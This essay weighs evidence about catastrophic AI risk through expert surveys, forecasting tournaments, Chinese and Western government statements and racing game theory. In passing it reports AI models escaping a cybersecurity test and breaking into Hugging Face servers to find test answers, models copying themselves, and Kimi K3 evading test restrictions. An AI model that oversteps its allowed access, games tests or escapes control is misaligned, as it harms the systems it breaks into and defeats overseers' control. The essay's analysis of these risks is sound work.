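Of all 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and also think that people generally exaggerate it. But a journalist who cited only one of the answers could report either that experts are alarmed or that nearly half of them are not.

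The link Field found between unfamiliarity with safety research and lack of concern also appears in the answers to particular questions. For example, 15% of people who knew the concept of "scalable oversight" well agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

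Selection could produce this link as easily as ignorance could. Suppose, as an invented example, that a survey of 100 researchers produces these results.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Know the safety concepts | 20 | 10 |
| Do not know them | 20 | 50 |

Two thirds of the researchers who know the concepts are worried, compared with two sevenths of those who don't. This table could have arisen if 30 of the researchers took a course on AI safety for reasons unrelated to their views, and the course persuaded about eleven of them. In that case, if the other 70 took the same course, about 47 of them would end up worried instead of 20.

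In another history, all 100 heard a five-minute version of the argument, which worried 40 of them. Half of those 40 went on to learn more, but only ten of the 60 who weren't worried did. Nobody changed their mind after the first five minutes, and making everyone take the course would not change anyone's view. The table is identical in both histories, so a survey that questions people once cannot distinguish them. Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that funded the study. They know the concepts because of their jobs, and their presence alone would produce some of the correlation.

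Researchers can separate the two histories only by asking the same people before and after they study the arguments. Field tried this on a small scale with reading passages, and opinions hardly changed. A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent an hour presenting the case for extinction risk and answering objections. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 audience members before and after the talk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies faced little outside interference, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

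Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This seems to fit the first history, in which people worry once they have looked, but the audience was self-selected. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the typical listener arrived thinking that doom was as likely as not. Researchers with little patience for the argument had stayed away. Soares also helped write the study, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

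### Months of argument

In the summer and autumn of 2022, Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was less exposed to this kind of self-selection. They brought specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a later study, most superforecasters earned that title in a large forecasting contest on world politics, and others through high accuracy on a public forecasting site. Earlier research had found that their advantage lasted for years.

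Superforecasters are a nearly ideal group of outsiders. Nobody chose them for their opinions about AI, and few relied on people worried about AI risk for their friendships or salaries. They exchanged written arguments with the specialists for several months, with prizes for both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

According to Grace and colleagues' summary of the results, the superforecasters ended with a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists, 2% among nuclear and biological specialists, and 4.75% among a small group who study existential risk in general. Months of discussion had barely brought the superforecasters and the specialists closer.

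Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. This question is a better match for the argument from silence. A tenth of humanity is some 800 million people, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. The AI specialists put the chance at 12%, and even the superforecasters, the least worried of the well-informed outsiders in this literature, put it at about 2%.

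In 2024 many of the same researchers published a smaller, more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree try to work out why. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and debating. At the end the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether outside testers would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

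The two groups disagreed much less about longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics seem to have expected the world to change slowly, with time to correct mistakes. Someone who cites their calm about this century should add that they were considerably worried about later ones.

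When people study an argument for weeks and remain unmoved, that is some evidence against it. Suppose superforecasters had a 50% chance of moving a long way towards the concerned side if the case for danger were sound, and a 15% chance if it were not. Their failure to move then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.85, or about 0.59, which lowers a 10% estimate that the case is sound to about 6%. Their weeks of study also make it hard to say that informed people are calm only because they have never looked at the argument.

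There are two reasons not to go further than that. First, the concerned participants heard the sceptics' best objections and did not change their minds either, so the same reasoning applies in the other direction. Second, the tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers as well as AI, and it ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and on the tournament's questions of that kind about AI, they underestimated progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The AI specialists gave 8.6%, which was also much too low.

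### How the format changes tiny probabilities

The tournament's organisers also found that estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked, which is a reason for caution in quoting these numbers. They asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

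If AI researchers respond in the same way, their 5% might mean little more than "not zero". Grace gives three arguments against this in AI Impacts' reply to critics. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, since nothing about the format suggests 5. Many respondents also answered 10%, 20% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny probability. Finally, the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the others' figures, although one would expect more thought to lower an inflated number.

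These points are fairly convincing about the people who answered 10% or more, but less so about the median, because 5% is also a natural answer for someone who has no estimate and wants to sound neither certain nor frightened. The lightning version is not obviously more accurate, since a list of very rare events may suggest to respondents that the right answer is also very low. The experiment mainly shows that most people in the general public have no particular number in mind until someone asks for one. Superforecasters should have this problem less because they work with probabilities all the time, and AI researchers probably fall somewhere in between.

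### The panels of 2025 and 2026

More recent panels have asked people to think for longer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the organisation behind the 2022 tournament, began in June 2025. Its AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters answer a new set of questions about once a month. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

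The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first about how important AI would be by 2040. The panel answered on a ten-point scale where electricity is level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is level 9 and the rise of human beings is level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average forecast among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. The experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average.

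This shift was towards expecting a bigger effect, and most panellists expected that effect to be good. 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. None of the survey results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted concerned deaths or extinction. A doubter may fairly cite the panel to show that informed outsiders are not gloomy about AI. But the optimists of 2023 often gave disaster a 5% chance as well, and the panel's optimists may do the same.

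The superforecasters' calm no longer seems to rest on a belief that very capable AI is far away. Their median date for AI that beats the best tenth of professionals at almost all non-physical work, if it comes this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. If they still think catastrophe is unlikely, they must mostly think that people will cope with such systems. Readers can examine that claim about AI and institutions directly, which is easier than examining the bare fact that superforecasters are calm.

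A study from late 2025 sounds far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic results within five years at 10% or more if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards in place, the estimates for all 24 risks were above 5%.

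The study counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy, so these are not forecasts of mass death. A single severe hurricane can cost over $100 billion. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks could be a catastrophe in this sense without killing anyone. The list of risks above 10% includes inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have had different harms in mind and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

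The 272 panellists also saw one another's answers between rounds, and some of them work on AI safety for a living, so their answers are not independent evidence. The study is good evidence that many specialists expect serious damage from AI soon. It doesn't show how many of them expect that damage to include a million deaths, and only that number is relevant to the argument from silence.

We can at least check how well such groups predict the pace of AI. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. An OpenAI model solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, within about three years. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that its forecasters, roughly junior AI professionals, made median predictions for 2025 tests of AI research ability that were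 mostly about right. Three quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

A more worried group did well on a question about the speed of AI progress, which a broad sample of researchers and the calm superforecasters had greatly underestimated. This is a modest reason to discount calm that depends on AI progressing slowly. It isn't evidence that the worried forecasters are right about extinction, since a person can correctly predict next year's test scores and still be wrong about what AI systems will do with their abilities.

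### Saying 5% and carrying on

Step 2 of the argument from silence says that experts who noticed a danger would act alarmed, but surveys measure what people believe, not how they act. A researcher who tells Grace in a survey that AI has a 5% chance of ending human civilisation, and then goes back to making image generators faster, has reported a danger without acting alarmed.

This gap appears repeatedly in the 2023 answers. Grace and colleagues described a well-known argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. When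 asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% chose a faster one.

Taken literally, these beliefs seem to call for more than this. Even if only a tenth of the median respondent's 5% stood for actual extinction, that would be a 0.5% chance of 8 billion deaths, or 40 million deaths on average. A doubter may conclude that the researchers do not really believe their own numbers. The survey paid $50 whether or not an answer was thoughtful, whereas giving up a research career is a large sacrifice, and people's choices often reveal more about their beliefs when they have more to lose.

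This has some force, but people can believe in a danger and still carry on. Many smokers sincerely accept that cigarettes may kill them. An AI researcher who resigned would hardly reduce the 5% risk, since someone else would take the job. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and may think the gamble is worth taking. Pluralistic ignorance may also play a part. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher who hears colleagues say this may never learn that the same colleagues would put the risk at 5%.

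If people who see a danger often carry on as usual, carrying on is weak evidence about whether someone sees one. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 5% has a 10% chance of doing something visible about it, such as changing jobs or warning the public, and one who puts it at zero has a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio for inaction, comparing the first researcher with the second, is then 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. An outsider learns far more from a researcher's survey answer, despite its faults.

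Some researchers have signed a public warning as well as answering surveys. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares recount that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, also signed.

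A signature is better evidence of alarm than an anonymous survey answer, because the signers put their reputations behind it, but it is weaker evidence than a resignation. The statement gave no probability and committed signers to nothing, so researchers could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and then continue their work. It was also easy to agree with. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters endorsed the same sentence, although only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did so a year later.

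The signatures of Hinton and Bengio deserve more weight than most. Both spent decades building AI outside the concerned group and became publicly alarmed late in their careers, so a selection filter that works on newcomers does not easily explain their views. If the argument from silence were right, we would expect people in their position to stay calm. But Field notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of research, believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. All three have known the technology and one another for decades, so their disagreement can hardly come from ignorance of how AI works.

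## What China and other governments say and do

The argument from silence relies heavily on rival governments, because their officials owe nothing to the people worried about catastrophic AI risk. China is the obvious test, since it and the United States do most of the world's work on the most capable AI systems.

By December 2026, Chinese scientists had been warning of extreme risks from AI for more than two years, regulators had included loss of control over AI in official documents, and the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal had published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. But the government kept promoting AI throughout the economy and dismissed American calls to slow down.

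### How Chinese concern grew

In May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Its co-authors included three senior figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing: the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zhang Yaqin and the policy scholar Xue Lan. *人工智能生存性风险* (Yao and Zhang, 2024), a paper on existential risk by two other scholars, at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more reserved. It noted that the danger depends on building AGI or superintelligence, and that obstacles to doing so remained.

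In August of that year, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. A month earlier, the Party's Central Committee had called for a system to oversee the safety of AI. In September, the country's internet regulator guided the release of a safety framework that included an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. According to the framework, one cannot rule out that future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

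In its expanded version of September 2025, the regulator added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A later expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. So the link between AI and human survival had appeared on an official Chinese website before the much better-known essay of November 2026.

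China also has a safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several of its leading AI institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the international AI summit in Paris. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded that year that its main role was to represent China in discussions abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, employs a large technical staff to test models. The association is therefore better evidence that Beijing wanted to take part in international discussions than that it was afraid of AI.

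The warnings reached a wider Chinese audience in January 2026, when the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), an interview on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said the central risks were failed alignment and loss of control. When the interviewer raised the usual reassurance that societies have always learned to manage new technologies, Zeng answered that no earlier tool was a fair comparison because superintelligence might think for itself and surpass people. He added that even a small mismatch with human values could become catastrophic as the system's abilities grew.

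In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. A third version of the safety framework came out in September, in both Chinese and English. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether the trend could escape human control.

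Anyone who said in 2025 that the Chinese were not worried was therefore partly wrong. Some of the evidence was in English, including the *Science* paper and Sheehan's article, but people who relied on general news coverage could easily have missed it. They knew of China's supposed silence only second-hand, as in Milstead's example of the early bishop.

### The dismissals of September 2026

After Coxon's resignation set off public alarm in the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a Cold War playbook. The proposal came from an American company that was ahead of its Chinese competitors, so officials could have rejected it whether or not they thought the danger was real. The word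 "fearmongering" is therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is informative because his ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and so is as likely as any outside body to learn what American AI laboratories have found. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on 13 September Chen set out six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. His greatest concern was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats. The essay does not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

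Chen's failure to mention extinction in an essay on state security is some of the best evidence a doubter can find in China, but it is still modest. A minister who worries about deepfakes may also worry about extinction and prefer not to frighten the public. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that senior Chinese officials regard extinction as a serious prospect. Suppose also that Chen had a 30% chance of mentioning it if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio of the omission is then 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the reader's estimate from 30% to 24%.

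Ordinary people in China seem less worried about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Doomsday warnings seem remote and Western to many in China, according to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by The Straits Times. In the article's hypothetical scenario, Beijing responds to a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible.

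That confidence depends on a government being able to shut an AI system down. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own territory, but it would have more trouble stopping copies running abroad, and Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download.

Censorship makes it harder to tell how the Chinese public feels about AI. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a blog post about how people might live alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a passage in which Liu begins to describe a prosperous communist future and then breaks off, worried that the rest would not get past the censors. If people hold back even hopeful predictions, the absence of gloomy ones in the Chinese press is weak evidence that few people believe them. When a tightly edited Party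 journal does print a frightening sentence, though, an editor probably chose to allow it.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay mostly about the practical difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing lists deepfakes that cross borders, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could make conflicts escalate. Qing considers the last risk on the list even more alarming. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own abilities, they might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

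According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as something closer to "intelligence burst". That reading would weaken the connection to Western theories of runaway self-improvement, but it would not affect the words about human survival.

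It is less clear whether Qing was speaking for the government. jacquesthibs notes that some people may read the passage as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. Xi's four proposals on AI, which Qing quotes at length, call for safety and control but do not mention human survival. But eleven days later the journal's website repeated the sentence word for word in a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it is unlikely to have been a slip.

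Qing's recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing wants governments to leave industry room to experiment, set red lines and keep AI under human control, but does not call for a slowdown. Since rival countries cannot yet agree on everything, Qing suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. This could be a sensible way to build trust, but it is an odd place to start for anyone who expects a threat to human survival within a few years. Qing also gives no source for the warning and does not estimate how likely the danger is.

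Even so, the sentence should change a reader's view of what Chinese officials think. Suppose there was a 30% chance that *Qiushi* would print it in 2026 if senior officials took extinction seriously, and a 10% chance if they didn't, since the warning also supports China's case for international rules. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader whose estimate had fallen to 24% after Chen's essay should raise it to about 49%, well above the original 30%. Qing's sentence changes the estimate more than Chen's silence did because the silence was easy to explain in other ways, and a Party journal has fewer other reasons to print a sentence like Qing's.

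### Washington, London and the United Nations

In 2023 the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction from AI. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. But Lee points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before Xi's visit, President Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He had also called efforts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

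Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes. The incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong, and it may not work even then. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon affair of 2023.

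Other leaders went further in public. On 23 November the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to seek an international agreement on human oversight when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

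These statements make it hard to claim that governments regard loss of control as science fiction. They are weaker evidence that governments fear mass death, because a leader can want people to stay in charge of AI for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping command of the military. The statements came after two months of headlines about American researchers who feared extinction. Burnham and Guterres may have found those researchers convincing, or they may have been responding to worried voters and member states, so their calls are weaker evidence than two separate investigations of the danger would be.

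### What a race says about belief

Governments' actions seem to support those who doubt catastrophic AI risk more than their words do. The United States and China are both building more capable AI as fast as they can, and people who expected the technology to kill them would presumably stop.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. Scientists and officials from many countries seemed to agree, but then went back to competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

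One possible answer is that they did not believe Hinton. Another, from game theory, is that two governments can both believe the danger is serious and race anyway. Suppose each can hold back or race, and the numbers below show how good each result is for country A and then for country B. These numbers already include the expected loss from an AI disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
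| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan told Thompson (2026) that the dynamic between the two countries is real.

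The danger in this example can be large. Suppose each country would lose 10 points in a disaster, and each country that races adds a 10% chance of one.

| Result for country A | Value without a disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Only A races | 5 | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| Only B races | 2 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 4 | 20% | 2 | 2 |

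Both governments believe their race has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster, but each still does better by racing. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the race that they think AI is safe.

Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, described the same trap for individuals. Liu expects that within a year AI will write low-level code, Liu's speciality, as well as humans do. Liu reasoned that slacking off or sabotaging the work would not help, because other companies' models would end Liu's career anyway, so there was no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Although Liu fears losing a job rather than dying, this is a clear case of someone helping to build a technology while expecting personal harm from it.

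The explanation fails once the danger is large enough. If each country that raced added a 45% chance of disaster instead of 10%, country A would get −5 by racing against B, and −2.5 by letting B race alone. If B held back, A would get 0.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A would therefore do better by holding back, whatever B did. With these numbers, the better choice changes when each racer adds 20 percentage points, for a total of 40% if both race. Racing is therefore some evidence that a government does not expect near-certain death, but a government might race whether it puts the risk at 1% or 20%.

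The level of added risk at which racing stops being worthwhile depends on how bad each government thinks a disaster would be, and how bad it would be to lose. If extinction subtracted 100 points instead of 10, racing would stop being worthwhile once each racer added 2 percentage points of risk. Fear of defeat raises that level. Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over", because a superintelligent China could disable American defences and keep the country permanently subservient. If a government values being left behind at −2 instead of 2, and a disaster subtracts 10 points, it will race against a racing rival even if doing so adds nearly 60 percentage points to the risk. Sheehan doubts that winning would give anyone such a decisive advantage, and told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. But a government acts on what it believes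 about winning, even if specialists disagree.

A government might also race towards near-certain doom if it thought its rival would cause the doom anyway. Suppose disaster is 90% likely if only one of two countries, A and B, races, and 95% likely if both do. If B races, A does slightly better by racing too, with a payoff of −5.5 instead of −7. But if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and −4 by racing. Each country would therefore keep a promise of restraint as long as it expected the other to keep it too. A government that saw the world this way would be desperate to talk about stopping.

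Neither Washington nor Beijing is desperate to talk about stopping. Trump said he wanted to leave AI as it was, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal. Their lack of interest in a deal is better evidence of what they believe than the race itself. As a rough guess, a government that expected almost certain doom might have a 10% chance of behaving this way, one that put the risk at 10% might have a 60% chance, and one that saw no danger might have an 80% chance. On those guesses, this behavior is about one-eighth as likely from a government that expects doom as from one that sees no danger, but three-quarters as likely from one that puts the risk at 10%. The doubter can reasonably infer that neither government thinks AI will almost certainly kill its people, but not that either thinks the risk is negligible.

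Even China's refusal to discuss slowing down is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous. Mutual restraint is worth less to the country that is behind, because it would preserve the other's lead. If China valued mutual restraint at 1.5 and an open race at 2, for example, it would refuse a deal that America wanted, even if both countries believed in the same danger. China might also doubt that it could check whether American companies were complying.

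Kyle Chan's argument about climate change suggests a better way to infer a government's beliefs from its conduct. China imports a great deal of oil and gas, so it would have built solar panels and electric cars for energy security alone. But that doesn't explain why it is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that these efforts show Chinese policymakers really believe in the danger of climate change.

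The equivalent for AI would be a sacrifice that only concern about catastrophic risk could explain. China's rules of May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents, but a government that fears hackers and disorder would want that anyway. A ban on training more powerful models at home would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe, and neither China nor the United States has imposed one. China did not always take climate change seriously either. Chan places the turning point in the late 2000s, and he thinks AI safety will similarly have to become a domestic priority before Beijing acts on it, because policymakers will otherwise resist it as a foreign demand.

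### Motives for calm and for alarm

Dong's explanation is that countries now compete to define the risks of AI. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and climate change has agreed indicators, but nobody can settle which AI risk is the greatest, so each side prefers the definition that suits it. Talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies central, both as the source of danger and as essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to discuss ethics and trustworthiness, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which supports its argument that a few rich countries should not monopolise the rules.

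This explains why a shared warning need not lead to cooperation. Each government can accept that AI is dangerous and still see a proposal for reducing the danger as an attempt to gain an advantage. Dong concludes that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should try different kinds of governance and learn from one another. That approach would work better for harms that countries can observe and correct than for a single failure that kills people everywhere.

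Dong goes too far in suggesting that people construct stories about risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. Whether an AI system broke out of a test environment does not depend on anyone's story, and Dong concedes that constructed risks can still be real. But the essay, which first appeared in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, gives good reason to treat official statements about AI partly as bargaining, whether they sound calm or frightened.

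The Chinese government has several reasons to sound calm. Admitting that AI might kill everyone would make it harder to refuse a slowdown that preserved America's lead. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The government also wants people to adopt AI. Its most important AI policy, "AI+", aims to put the technology into manufacturing, science and many other activities. And because the ruling party promises order, it has little to gain from telling citizens that it might be unable to stop an AI.

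China has reasons to sound alarmed too, especially about American systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find material about the test. In a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and presents Xi's proposals as the remedy.

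Chen's essay is similar. It warns that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This is as much a complaint about a rival's weapon as a warning about AI. American officials also have mixed motives. Those who want to win the AI race have reason to downplay the danger of racing and emphasize the danger of losing, and companies that oppose regulation can repeat both claims.

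A statement is most informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. It would have been very informative if China's foreign ministry had praised Amodei's proposal, or if Trump had warned that American companies were endangering the world. Qing's sentence about human survival is moderately informative. It supports China's call for global governance, but it also makes China's refusal to slow down look reckless, and Qing did not limit the warning to American models.

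### Whose evidence the Chinese warnings rest on

A second country's alarm is stronger evidence if it is based on that country's own findings. Suppose the warnings of American researchers had a likelihood ratio of 3, and Chinese warnings would have the same ratio if they were fully independent. A reader who started with an estimate of 10% would go to 25% after the American warnings and to 50% after both. If Chinese officials had only repeated what Americans said, the estimate should stay at 25%.

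Much of the Chinese discussion repeats Western sources. On 10 September the state-run website Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report about a "doomsday warning". *2026*, a blog post comparing the American and Chinese press (Cowhig, 2026), translates the report. It relayed an article from the American outlet Axios about three researchers at Anthropic, so the alarm that Chinese readers saw in their own press came from a single company in San Francisco.

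Longer Chinese articles rely on similar material. Zhong's argument that humans could lose control of AI draws on Bostrom's paperclip story, warnings by Elon Musk and Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of getting completely out of control, although it also reports LeCun's objection. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu 2026), a column on the Chinese website Sina, takes its account of existential risk from two institutes at Oxford University and its forecast from Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Even the 2024 *Science* paper, which has three authors from Tsinghua, was written jointly with Hinton and Bengio. These ties make Beijing less independent of the concerned group than the argument from silence assumes, so its alarm is also less independent as evidence.

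Some of the evidence for AI risk, however, comes from China. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two widely available models, one of them made by the Chinese company Alibaba, could copy themselves onto a computer without human help. Alibaba's model succeeded in 90% of trials. The experiment tested whether the models could do this when told to, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI would try to escape unprompted. In 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder called the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". These findings support the claim that advanced systems are hard to control, but they do not show that such systems would kill large numbers of people.

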